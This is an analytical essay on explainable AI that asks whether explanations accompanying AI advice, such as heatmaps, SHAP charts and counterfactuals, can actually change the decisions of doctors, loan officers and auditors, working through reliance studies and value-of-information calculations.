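# Must Explanations Bear on the User's Decision? Relevant and Irrelevant Explanations of AI Advice

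## AI advice, explanations and the assumption of relevance

Many AI systems give a prediction or recommendation to a person, such as a doctor, loan officer or judge, who then decides what to do. The inner workings of most modern systems are opaque, so designers often accompany the recommendation with information such as a chart of the factors that mattered, a percentage, or a paragraph of reasons. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for producing this information. Much of the field's promise rests on the expectation that people decide better with the information than without it, which can only be true if the information bears on the decision.

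A hospital doctor has a patient who is struggling to breathe. She knows the patient's symptoms and has the laboratory results and a chest X-ray. An AI system gives her a score for the likelihood of pneumonia and adds a heatmap to the X-ray, colouring the parts of the image that most influenced the score. How the heatmap affects her decision depends on where the colour lies. If it covers a patch of lung she already found suspicious, she carries on as before. If it covers a patch she had passed over, she can look again and perhaps change her mind. If it covers the collarbone, she has a reason to discount the score, because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

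The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that put 457 hospital clinicians in roughly this position. Half saw the scores alone and half saw scores with heatmaps. Without any AI, their diagnoses were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers also trained models to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as thin bone, well outside the lungs. The biased scores cut accuracy by 11.3 points alone and by 9.1 with heatmaps, a difference that could be due to chance. So heatmaps did highlight irrelevant areas, as in the collarbone case, but this didn't measurably help the clinicians as a group. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author,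 attributed the problem to the clinician having to understand "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

### Advice, explanations and reliance

AI advice is a prediction or recommendation from an AI system that a person may follow or override. Transparency information is anything users see about the system or its output beyond the advice itself, such as reasons, accuracy figures, data sources or confidence. An explanation is transparency information that a designer offers as a reason for, or an account of, a particular piece of advice. The heatmap is an explanation, but a line giving the model's accuracy in trials as 88% is only transparency information.

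Reliance means following AI advice, and researchers measure it by what people do. Trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Of the 22 experiments they review, 20 used a multi-step design. Typically, a participant decides alone, sees the advice and then decides again, so the experimenter can observe who switched and whether the switch was a good one.

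Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Selective reliance is following right advice more often than wrong advice. The literature usually uses the term "appropriate reliance". Some authors define it as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, while others score it by counting good outcomes. An explanation can also produce a mere reliance shift, which changes how often people follow advice by about the same amount whether the advice is right or wrong.

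In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Overall "appropriate reliance" still rose, by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. This overall measure can rise whenever people follow more advice and enough of it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against reading the contrast as evidence that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

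All of these terms assume that advice can be right or wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, so researchers can measure reliance on advice about them but have no obvious way to measure overreliance.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for an output. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It estimates how much the output changes when a feature is added to others, averaged over the possible orders of adding them. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, fits a simple linear model to those outputs and reports its coefficients. Attributions for images are usually shown as a heatmap, or saliency map. Grad-CAM, a common technique, computes the heatmap from the gradients at a neural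 network's last convolutional layer, which measure how strongly the output would respond to changes there.

Similar examples are cases from the training data that resemble the current one, often the "nearest neighbours" by the model's measure of similarity. A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have altered the output, as in "if your income had been above $3,000, your loan would have been approved".

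Confidence scores show how certain the model is, either as a percentage for the whole output or as a map over an image. Designers commonly present them as explanations, although they don't include reasons for the output.

Written rationales have become common with large language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which physicians were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three forms of advice: the model's standard output, a differential diagnosis (a list of candidate conditions) or a "chain of thought" that sets out reasoning step by step.

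Unlike other kinds of explanation, citations and source passages let the user check the advice against something outside the model. Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did this, and trusted the system less when its decision contradicted the evidence shown with it. Participants who used the evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. These are correlations, so people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to check the evidence.

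### The assumption

Showing any of this to someone with a choice to make assumes that it bears on that choice. Designers rarely state this assumption, but Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) come close in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They gave student and qualified radiographers heatmaps over X-rays of arms and hands, followed by a diagnosis with a percentage confidence, and wrote that the heatmap "will allow the participant to determine" whether the output relates to the appropriate area of the image. Their model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The AI feedback improved accuracy in most conditions, but not when the AI was wrong, which is when being able to determine this would have helped participants most.

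More often the assumption is implicit in how explanations are evaluated. In an evaluation of *PulmoX-Net*, a system that classifies chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed heatmaps for 100 images. They found that 95% of the maps corresponded at least partly with the expected abnormality, and gave them a mean plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. But the model had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review cannot show whether the maps look different when the model is wrong, which a doctor needs to know.

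*TrustNet*, a paper on detecting strokes in CT scans, compares heatmaps for right and wrong outputs, using six images. When the model correctly found a stroke, the heatmap highlighted the damaged tissue, but when it raised a false alarm, the colour fell on unimportant regions. If that pattern held in general, it would help clinicians judge positive results. The heatmaps seem less useful for negative results. The colour was "diffuse or misplaced" when the model missed a stroke, and sparse or over non-diagnostic regions when there was no stroke to find. It is hard to see how a clinician would tell those apart, and six images are too few to settle the question.

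Sometimes the stated aim of an explanation is trust and adoption rather than a better decision. *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* calls an understanding of why the AI labelled an image as it did "crucial for clinician trust and adoption". But trust and adoption can rise without any gain in judgement, and there is evidence that even empty explanations can raise trust.

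Regulators have relied on the same assumption. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning. That review helps only if it can expose a bad output.

Few studies could check the assumption, at least in medical imaging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rejected 192 papers after reading them in full, 90 of them because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. In the 51 remaining studies, feature attribution was more clearly associated with better opinions of the system than with better decisions. Explanations by example or by medical concept did somewhat better on both.

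Some studies report favourable results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw heatmaps with the scans. However, they had already read the same 912 images without heatmaps, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images a second time. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* gives a more telling example, a photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition. The saliency map covered the eyes, and a specialist remarked that it drew attention to their downward slant, a classic sign of the syndrome. Participants who saw explanations improved more on this image than those who saw only the AI's prediction. The researchers picked the image because the groups differed so much on it, so although it shows how a heatmap can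 help, it can't be used to estimate how often heatmaps do.

### Three senses of "relevant"

People who call an explanation relevant may mean that it is faithful, diagnostic or decision-relevant. A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output. A diagnostic explanation changes the probability that the advice is right. A decision-relevant explanation could change which of the available actions is best for the user. A piece of information can have any one of these properties without the other two.

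An explanation can be faithful to the model without being relevant to the user's decision. For example, an AI system might outline the carotid artery on live video of a pituitary operation, with a saliency map that correctly marks the pixels that produced the outline. If the map marks much the same pixels whether the outline is accurate or three millimetres off, the surgeon learns something true about the model but nothing about where to drill. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate mock-ups of such displays, and one objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". The surgeons preferred displays of certainty and did not rank the saliency map significantly above the outline alone. However, the study used a single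 still image and recorded preferences, not performance.

Suppose that a hospital's records show the pneumonia score to be right for 92% of patients who stood for their X-ray and for 85% of those who lay in bed. The words "taken in bed" beneath the score are then *diagnostic only*. They lower the probability that the advice is right, but they don't describe how the model computed it. If treatment is the best choice at either figure, the doctor should still treat the patient. One of Khan's surgeons raised this problem with the certainty score, asking whether 75% is "good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid". A number helps when it can change the decision by crossing some threshold, which a formal test can check.

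*Decision-relevant only.* Now suppose the note reads, "The system has sent this X-ray to the radiologist on duty, who will report within twenty minutes." The score is as likely to be right as before, and the doctor has learned nothing about how it was produced. But if the patient is stable, the best action may have changed from treating now to waiting.

The properties often occur together. The heatmap over thin bone had all three. It reflected what drove the pneumonia score, a score driven by bone is less believable, and a doctor who doubts the score may do better to rely on her own reading. The clinicians' results show that having all three properties does not guarantee that an explanation will be used. Faithfulness is also not always necessary. In the Noonan case, the benefit came from looking again at the patient's eyes and would have come even if the map had misrepresented how the model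 worked.

Decision relevance also concerns the *best* action, not what people actually do. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine an explanation that changes a judge's decision for the worse. The judge rejects a plea agreement because the explanation lists the defendant's unstable employment and criminal record as the most important features, even though the model predicts a low risk of reoffending.

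### Who is deciding what

An explanation is relevant to someone with a particular choice to make, and the doctor at the bedside is only one such person.

| Who decides | The choice | What could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| User of the advice | Follow or override it in this case | Signs that this particular output is wrong |
| Buyer | Adopt the system or not | Accuracy on cases like the buyer's own; the cost of errors |
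| Affected person | Contest the outcome, or change something and reapply | The factors that settled the case; changes that would reverse it |
| Auditor or regulator | Approve, restrict or refuse | Use of forbidden factors; error rates for different groups |
| Developer | Release the model or repair it | Patterns of error; shortcuts the model learned from its training data |

The same explanation can be relevant to one person's decision and irrelevant to another's. Say a bank's model rejects an applicant, and a counterfactual shows that another $200 of income would have reversed the result. The applicant can act on that. The loan officer who must accept or override the rejection learns that the case was close, which she may already have known, and the buyer who chose the system a year ago learns almost nothing. A chart showing that gender weighed heavily in the score would give an auditor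 grounds to refuse approval and the applicant grounds to complain, regardless of whether it helped the officer judge the chance of repayment.

Martens and colleagues list five purposes for explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, revealing erroneous reasoning so that someone can correct it, improving models, and long-term learning. Of these, revealing erroneous reasoning most directly helps a person decide whether to follow advice. A display built for another purpose may achieve it without helping her decide. Martens and colleagues also distinguish two questions that applicants easily confuse, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". An answer to the first helps an applicant contest the decision but need not include any information about her finances.

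### Irrelevance among the ways explanations fail

The same paper sorts poor explanations by root cause, with examples from credit scoring. An explanation is unfaithful if, for example, it cites employment stability when the model does not use it. It is incoherent if it confuses the person who receives it, as when a lay applicant gets a SHAP chart as the reason for a rejection. It is irrelevant if it does not fit the context or the user's needs, or has too much or too little detail, as when it names every available feature though most had no effect on the decision. The paper also lists explanations that are unstable (two runs give different answers), revealing (they disclose private or proprietary information), unnecessary or cherry-picked.

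The typology usefully lists irrelevance as a separate failure, since a designer can fix unfaithfulness and incoherence and still have an irrelevant explanation. But the example concerns features that were irrelevant to the *model*. A short, accurate and clear chart of the three features that did matter to the model would avoid that problem and might still give the loan officer nothing to act on. The typology covers that chart only if "user needs" includes what the user has to decide. It is also a synthesis from the literature and the authors' experience, and they leave the frequency and severity of each failure to future research.

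*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) classifies failures differently, by whether they come from the system or the user. System failures produce misleading or contradictory explanations. User-side failures arise even when the prediction is accurate and the explanation faithful. The explanation may contradict what an expert knows, a cognitive bias may distort how someone reads it, or there may be a "mismatch" between its form and what the user wanted. Mismatch is the closest of these to irrelevance. The paper cites a workshop on a diagnostic tool in which many doctors said they would rather have alternative hypotheses than the feature attributions the designers had built in. But mismatch is defined by the user's expectations, which are a loose guide to relevance. If a doctor expects a heatmap, gets one and likes it, there is no mismatch, even if no heatmap the system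 could produce would change what she ought to do.

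## Working out whether information could change the decision

A designer can often calculate whether a piece of information could change what a user ought to do, and how much the change would be worth. The designer compares how well a person who makes perfect use of everything she sees would do with the information and without it. The difference is the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026), a paper about when an AI agent should ask its user a question, traces the idea to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer from 1961. Designers can use this measure to test whether an explanation is relevant to a decision without relying on what users expect or like.

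### What to write down first

The designer lists the actions open to the user, the possible states (the unknown facts that determine which action is best), the payoff of each action in each state, and what the user already sees. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use the example of a traveller choosing a flight with AI help. The actions are to book or not to book, and the state is whether the flight will be late. The payoffs might penalise booking a late flight most heavily. The traveller sees the route, the carrier, recent delays and the AI's prediction. The designer also needs some idea of how this information relates to lateness, for instance from a set of past flights with their predictions and outcomes.

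Nobody can judge whether a person chose well without knowing the payoffs. A traveller with a connection to catch and one with a free afternoon should respond differently to the same 30% risk of delay. The outcome isn't enough to judge the choice either, since taking an umbrella may still have been the best choice given the forecast, even if the day stays dry. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision. In the other 29, participants may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers scored.

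It is easy to make mistakes when listing what the user already sees. An AI system may be right in 90% of all cases but much less often when a doctor disagrees with it, and she mostly has to choose between its answer and her own when they disagree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that when a person decides with AI help, the relevant quantity is the joint value of the AI's signal and the person's own, whereas a better benchmark score is evidence only about the AI's signal.

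### The formulas

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this machinery to explanations. Write $a$ for an action, $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of available actions, $s$ for the state, and $u(a,s)$ for the payoff (or utility) of taking action $a$ when the state is $s$. The prior, $p(s)$, is the probability of each state before any signal arrives. Someone with only the prior should choose the action with the best average payoff:

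$$R_\varnothing = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The sum weights the payoff in each state by that state's probability, $\max$ picks the action with the highest total, and $\varnothing$ means "no signal".

Now suppose that she sees a signal $V$, which takes a particular value $v$ in each case. $V$ might be "the heatmap" and $v$ the heatmap for this patient. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

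$$p(s \mid v) = \frac{p(v,s)}{\sum_{s'} p(v,s')}$$

The numerator is how often $v$ and $s$ occur together, and the denominator is how often $v$ occurs at all, summed over every state $s'$. She then picks the best action for those beliefs. Averaged over all the values that the signal might take, her payoff is

$$R_V = \sum_{v} p(v) \, \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \sum_{s} p(s \mid v)\,u(a,s)$$

and the value of information is $\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$.

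The two $R$ formulas differ in where the $\max$ stands. Without the signal she chooses once for all cases, and with it she chooses again for each value of $v$. So $\Delta$ is above zero only if no single action is best for every value of the signal. It can't fall below zero, because an ideal decision-maker is free to ignore what she sees. (Real people are not so good at ignoring things.)

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She loses 100 if she is caught in the rain without it and 50 if she carries it on a dry day. She should therefore carry it whenever the chance of rain is above one in three, so a forecast that cuts the chance from 60% to 40% doesn't change her decision. The paper also gives a formula for how much a user gains from a signal $V_1$ when she already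 has another, $V_2$. The gain is $R_{V_1 \cup V_2} - R_{V_2}$, where $\cup$ means that she sees both. A signal can be worthless alone but valuable when combined with another. For example, if the state depends on whether two random bits differ, one bit tells her nothing about the state, but she can work it out from both. A designer who tests displays one at a time could therefore discard two that would be useful together.

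### Three signals

In an invented example, a doctor and an AI system disagree about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the AI is right in 70% of such disagreements. Since this is a yes/no question, the doctor is right whenever the AI is wrong. She can follow the AI or keep her own answer. Her payoff is 1 if her final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so her expected payoff is her expected accuracy. Without further information, following the AI gives 0.70 and keeping her own answer gives 0.30, so $R_\varnothing = 0.70$.

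Signal A is a heatmap with most of its colour outside the lungs. It appears in 20% of the disagreements, and in those the AI is right only 25% of the time. In the remaining 80% the AI is right 81.25% of the time, which keeps the overall figure at 70%. The doctor should keep her own answer when signal A appears and follow the AI otherwise:

$$0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.8125 = 0.15 + 0.65 = 0.80$$

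Her expected accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so signal A is worth 0.10.

Signal B is the note "taken in bed", which came up earlier as an example of information that is diagnostic only. It also appears in 20% of disagreements, but then the AI is right 55% of the time, against 73.75% otherwise. That is well below 70%, but still better than the 45% she would get by keeping her own answer. She should follow the AI either way:

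$$0.2 \times 0.55 + 0.8 \times 0.7375 = 0.11 + 0.59 = 0.70$$

Signal B is worth nothing to her.

Signal C is the sentence "This result reflects an analysis of image features", which sometimes appears under the score. It is a placebic explanation, which means it has the form of an explanation but gives no information about the advice. The AI is right 70% of the time whether or not the sentence appears, so the signal's value is 0.

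B and C get the same score, but B's zero is fragile. Suppose that the doctor can also ask a colleague, and that asking is worth 0.65 (the colleague is right 75% of the time, say, and the delay costs 0.10). When she has no signal, following the AI is still best, at 0.70. When signal B appears, asking gives her 0.65 and following only 0.55, so she should ask:

$$0.2 \times 0.65 + 0.8 \times 0.7375 = 0.13 + 0.59 = 0.72$$

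Signal B is now worth 0.02, although the note is the same and the AI is no better or worse.

| Signal | AI right when it appears | AI right otherwise | Value with two actions | Value if she can also ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 81.25% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 55% | 73.75% | 0 | 0.02 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |

This assumes that asking the colleague is worth 0.65 whether or not signal B appears. If the colleague also finds X-rays taken in bed hard to read, the gain shrinks and may disappear.

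A change in the payoffs can also give signal B value. Suppose there is no colleague, and wrongly following the AI now carries an extra penalty of 0.5. Following is then best only if the AI's chance of being right is above 60%. Signal B takes that chance below 60%, and the note is worth 0.025. No change in actions or payoffs will give signal C value. A designer who finds a value of zero should therefore check whether the signal is uninformative or only fails to cross a threshold. In the second case, a new option for the user may be more useful than a new display.

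These values also don't account for the effort of reading. The agent in *Value of Information* subtracts a penalty for asking a question from the expected benefit and asks only if the result is positive. A designer can treat reading time the same way. A gain of 0.02 per disagreement may not justify a note that every doctor has to read every time.

Medicine has cases much like Signal B. In *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020) discuss a disease that kills nearly everyone who goes untreated and that rapid tests often miss. They use a model by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, in which a doctor treats once the probability of disease passes a "therapeutic threshold", the point where the expected benefits and harms of treating balance those of not treating. In their illustration, the threshold is 2% and a negative test cuts the odds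 of disease to a tenth. If a patient's probability was above about 20% before the test, the doctor should treat regardless of the result. For example, a negative result lowers a 30% probability to about 4%, a large drop that still leaves it above the threshold.

Boyles and colleagues also describe ways such a test can become useful again, much as signal B did when the doctor could ask a colleague. A negative result may lead the doctor to look for other kinds of meningitis, and one of the rapid tests also detects resistance to a standard drug, which affects the choice of treatment.

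### Why an ideal reader needs no explanation

Software usually produces an explanation from the data on the case and the model's output. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker who sees both of those things. Their Proposition 1 reads

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

where $X$ stands for the features (the data on the case, such as the X-ray), $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction and $Z$ for the explanation. Her best expected payoff with all three is the same as with the first two.

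The proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. According to the theorem, a signal that you can produce from another without knowing the state, whether by calculating, discarding or adding noise, is never more useful than the original, whatever the actions and payoffs. Someone who has the X-ray and the score can produce the heatmap by running the method that draws it, so adding the heatmap can't make the information more useful. It can't make the information less useful either, because the person can discard it. Together, the X-ray and the score are therefore just as useful without the heatmap as with it.

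The heatmap may still be correct and informative. But the ideal decision-maker has already taken in the whole image and knows how often every pattern in it occurs with pneumonia, so she learns nothing from the heatmap. By a corollary in the same paper, she learns nothing from the prediction either. If she sees all of the model's inputs, then $R_{X \cup \hat{Y}} = R_X$, and she doesn't need AI advice.

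Signal A is worth 0.10 because we assumed that the doctor knew only that she and the AI disagreed. If we assume instead that she has the image and uses it perfectly, the same heatmap is worth 0. The value depends on whether "what the user already sees" means what is on her screen or what she has taken in.

Some of what designers call explanations give the user new information, which can be valuable even to an ideal decision-maker. The proposition does not cover these. If a loan officer sees ten of the two hundred variables in a credit model, a chart that reveals the value of an eleventh can tell her something new. A passage from a patient's old records can do the same for a doctor if neither the doctor nor the model had it.

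### What a real reader can gain, and what she has to bring

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use an encrypted message to explain the gap between ideal and real readers. In standard information theory, an intercepted message carries as much information about the enemy's plans in code as in plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. Anyone else would much rather have the plain text. They therefore define information relative to the prediction methods the reader can use. By this measure, decoding creates usable information, although it adds none for a reader with unlimited computing power.

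*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure, and adds that the order of the data also matters for a limited observer. Both papers deal mainly with machine learning systems. They help explain why a heatmap might help a doctor who already has the whole X-ray in front of her, but we can't learn from them how much it helps.

Guo and colleagues describe some ways in which a decision-maker can fall short of the ideal. One who is "misinformed" sees a blurred version of the data, and an explanation can help if it is easier to read than the data are. One who is "misoptimizing" has the right beliefs but chooses erratically, and an explanation may help her judge when to defer to the model. An "uninformed" decision-maker doesn't know how the data or the predictions relate to the truth, so he can't tell a good reason from a bad one, and a chart of important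 features is no use to him. He needs an explanation that gives him direct information about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, had already stated this last case as a theorem. They distinguish a person's understanding of the true answers, of the model's answers, and of the model's errors. An explanation derived from the model alone can help her predict the model's answers when she can't see them. Once she sees the prediction, they argue, such an explanation can't improve her understanding of the truth or of the model's errors unless she brings intuitions, meaning any task-specific knowledge, such as where the prostate lies or what a word means.

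The argument is that the explanation comes from the model, which has already given its best guess, so the explanation can't add any information about the truth. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who has to sort texts by topic but doesn't understand human language. The model labels a text "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with this label. He can't tell whether the association is sensible, so he can't use it to catch a mistake, and he does best to follow the model every time.

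According to Chen and colleagues, a reader can catch a model's mistakes in two ways. She may judge that the model used something irrelevant, such as race in a prediction of reoffending, or that it used something relevant in the wrong way, such as by treating more education as a sign that someone will reoffend. The collarbone heatmap lets a doctor catch a mistake in the first way, but only because she knows where the lungs are.

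A user's intuitions can also mislead her. In a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The word was a clue because paid writers had invented the fake reviews about hotels in Chicago, and people who make up a stay tend to name the city and leave out details like the street. Yet most readers would call the word irrelevant and trust the model less. An explanation could teach readers that the word is a clue and so expand their intuitions, but a reader who only checks the explanation against what she already believes will reject good advice.

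The theorem applies only to explanations that come from the model alone, so it does not cover a confidence score that someone has calibrated against true answers. Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with people. Participants agreed with the model more often when the researchers removed their chance to use intuitions, and also when the explanation matched the intuitions they had. We would expect this if people check explanations against what they know, but Chen and colleagues say that the experiments do not directly substantiate the theorems.

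Together, the two results mean that an explanation computed from the model and the case helps neither the ideal decision-maker, who knows too much to need it, nor the alien, who can't use it without knowing more about the task. It can only help people who know enough about the task to judge the explanation but have not already extracted all the information in the case.

Making AI advice easier to interpret does not guarantee better decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theory paper, considers a decision-maker who can pay to collect more information after seeing AI advice. When the advice is easy to interpret, she may find it good enough and stop there. This can be rational for her because she saves the cost, but her decisions may be worse than if the advice had been harder to interpret. For example, a doctor might order fewer second scans because the heatmap is so clear, and the patient,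 who doesn't share in the saving, may be worse off.

### What this does to a strict relevance requirement

A strict rule might let designers show only information that could change the best action, given everything else on the screen. For an ideal decision-maker, no heatmap, SHAP chart or counterfactual computed from visible data would meet this rule, and neither would advice computed from the same data. The rule would therefore forbid AI advice along with its explanations, which no one could have wanted.

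The requirement has to be about what a particular kind of user would miss without the explanation. This is more sensible but also much easier to satisfy on paper, because a designer can defend almost any display by saying it helps people notice things. I think the designer should have to name the information that users fail to use and say why this display would help them use it. That claim should be specific enough for someone to check, such as "Radiologists overlook faint shadows behind the heart, and the map marks them," rather than a general one such as "Explanations support understanding."

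The ideal calculation is still useful because it gives an upper limit on how much the case data can improve decisions. If even perfect use of the data would barely beat making the same decision every time, using the data better can't help much.

### Three quantities to measure

Guo and colleagues turn this into three measurements. The *theoretic value* is

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{E}} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

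which is how much an ideal decision-maker gains from the case data. The explanation $Z$ doesn't appear in the formula. The authors regard this as an advantage, since a designer can find out whether a decision leaves any room for explanations before building one.

The *human-complementary value* is the part of that possible improvement that people don't already achieve without the explanation. Researchers collect the decisions people make without it, $A^H$, and give them to an ideal decision-maker as her only signal. Her expected payoff is $R_{A^H}$. She does at least as well as the people because she knows how much to trust their decisions and would reverse them if they were usually wrong. The human-complementary value is $R_X - R_{A^H}$.

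The *behavioral value* is what happens when real people get the explanation:

$$\Delta_{\text{behavioral}} = B - B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$$

Here $B$ is people's average payoff with the explanation and $B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ is their average payoff without it, ideally from an experiment that assigns the explanation at random. This value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the prior. The authors note that the task design is poor in that case, and that telling people the base rate could help.

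In the medical example, a physician decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5 in either case. The data are chest X-rays and records from a large hospital database. Since every X-ray is unique, an ideal decision-maker with a list of past images and outcomes would seem to know every patient's outcome, so the paper groups similar images and checks its estimates on held-out cases.

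The theoretic value is about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, so explanations could help. But the four kinds of explanation that the authors tried had much less value than this by themselves. The two based on similar cases had more than LIME and SHAP. In every case, most of the available value was in the X-rays, and a physician could get it only by reading them better.

The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the "human" decisions on their own captured almost none of the available value. The authors generated these decisions by applying a rule-based model to radiologists' reports, and they inferred the "disease", cardiac dysfunction, from blood tests. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it isn't a finding about doctors. It also includes no behavioral value, because no one made decisions with the explanations.

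The auditing example has all three quantities. An auditor has to decide whether someone trained a language model on toxic comments. She sees a prompt, the text the model generated, and an explanation from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many "features", each of which tends to become active for a recognisable kind of text. The explanation describes between one and five of the most important features. The payoff is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

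The explanation's value to an ideal auditor rises up to three features and then levels off. With three features, the explanation supplies all but about 4% of the theoretic value, so an ideal auditor hardly needs the text. The measured auditor's accuracy, however, didn't improve with one or two features, and then rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. A designer using only the ideal calculation would have stopped at three, although the fourth and fifth features seem to have helped this auditor use information that was already there.

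However, the auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, rather than a person, and the same model wrote the descriptions of the features. People might gain more from the extra features, or they might find five descriptions tiresome and read none of them.

Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed two published experiments with human participants. In one, participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations added almost nothing to the information already in people's own answers, and the measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.01. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this disappointing result. In the other, participants were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews, and there was much more to gain. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 and similar examples by 0.08, though randomly placed highlights helped too. The framework would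 lead us to expect this difference between the experiments, but Guo and colleagues knew both results when they did the analysis, so the difference is weaker evidence than a prediction made before an experiment would be.

### What the designer may not know

The calculation needs a true answer for each case and enough past cases to estimate how often each signal occurs with each answer. Personal and moral questions may not have a true answer. Medical questions usually do, but it may be expensive to obtain, and researchers may substitute something else, as Guo and colleagues did with blood tests. In the pneumonia example, a hospital would need a set of cases in which its doctors and the AI disagreed, with confirmed diagnoses. Average accuracy from the manufacturer's trial would not be enough.

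Users may also know things that the data leave out, such as what a doctor learned by talking to the patient. Guo and colleagues suggest using people's decisions as evidence of such private information. If an ideal decision-maker does better with the model's data and the human decisions together than with the model's data alone, then people know something that isn't in the model's data, and the ceiling has to go up. This method detects only knowledge that people act on, so it would miss something important that the doctor noticed but discounted.

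Private information can also make a display more useful than it looks. If a display shows in every case that the model is right in 70% of disagreements, it can't help anyone tell one case from another. But it may lead a doctor with good private information to give that information more weight. Guo and colleagues point out that measuring the value of an explanation in isolation doesn't capture this effect.

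The payoffs are perhaps the hardest part. Doctors may reasonably weigh a missed diagnosis differently in a young patient and an old one. Boyles and colleagues report just one attempt to measure the therapeutic threshold for tuberculous meningitis, which found values from 51.4% for a very stable patient to 0% for a very unstable one. The biopsy example assigns the same payoff of 0.5 to leaving a sick patient alone as to sparing a healthy one, which few doctors would accept.

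When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues propose repeating the calculation for every threshold at which a user might switch actions. In the two-action version of the pneumonia example, signal B has value for any doctor whose threshold for following the AI is between 55% and 73.75%, and signal A for any threshold between 25% and 81.25%. Signal A is at least as useful as signal B at every threshold, so a designer choosing between them doesn't need to know the payoffs. They also suggest reporting a signal's lowest value across the thresholds. Over the full range from 0 to 100% this will often be zero, since few signals can change the decision of someone who acts on the slightest suspicion, so it makes more sense to consider only thresholds that users might have.

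A list of payoffs can also leave out things people care about. Boyles and colleagues observe that a confirmed diagnosis may make a patient more willing to complete a long, unpleasant treatment. If the calculation includes only the decision to start treatment, a test that confirms what the doctor was going to treat anyway has a value of zero.

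## Information owed to people even when no decision turns on it

Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application. By the time she asks why, the appeal deadline has passed, another lender has lent her the money, and she doesn't intend to borrow again. An explanation has no value to her under the value-of-information test, because it can't change anything she does. Does the bank still owe her one?

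The case is artificial, but it helps separate reasons for explaining AI decisions that usually occur together. Most rejected applicants could appeal or reapply, and would also like to know why a bank turned them down. This applicant can't appeal or reapply, but would still like to know why.

### Explanation as a means

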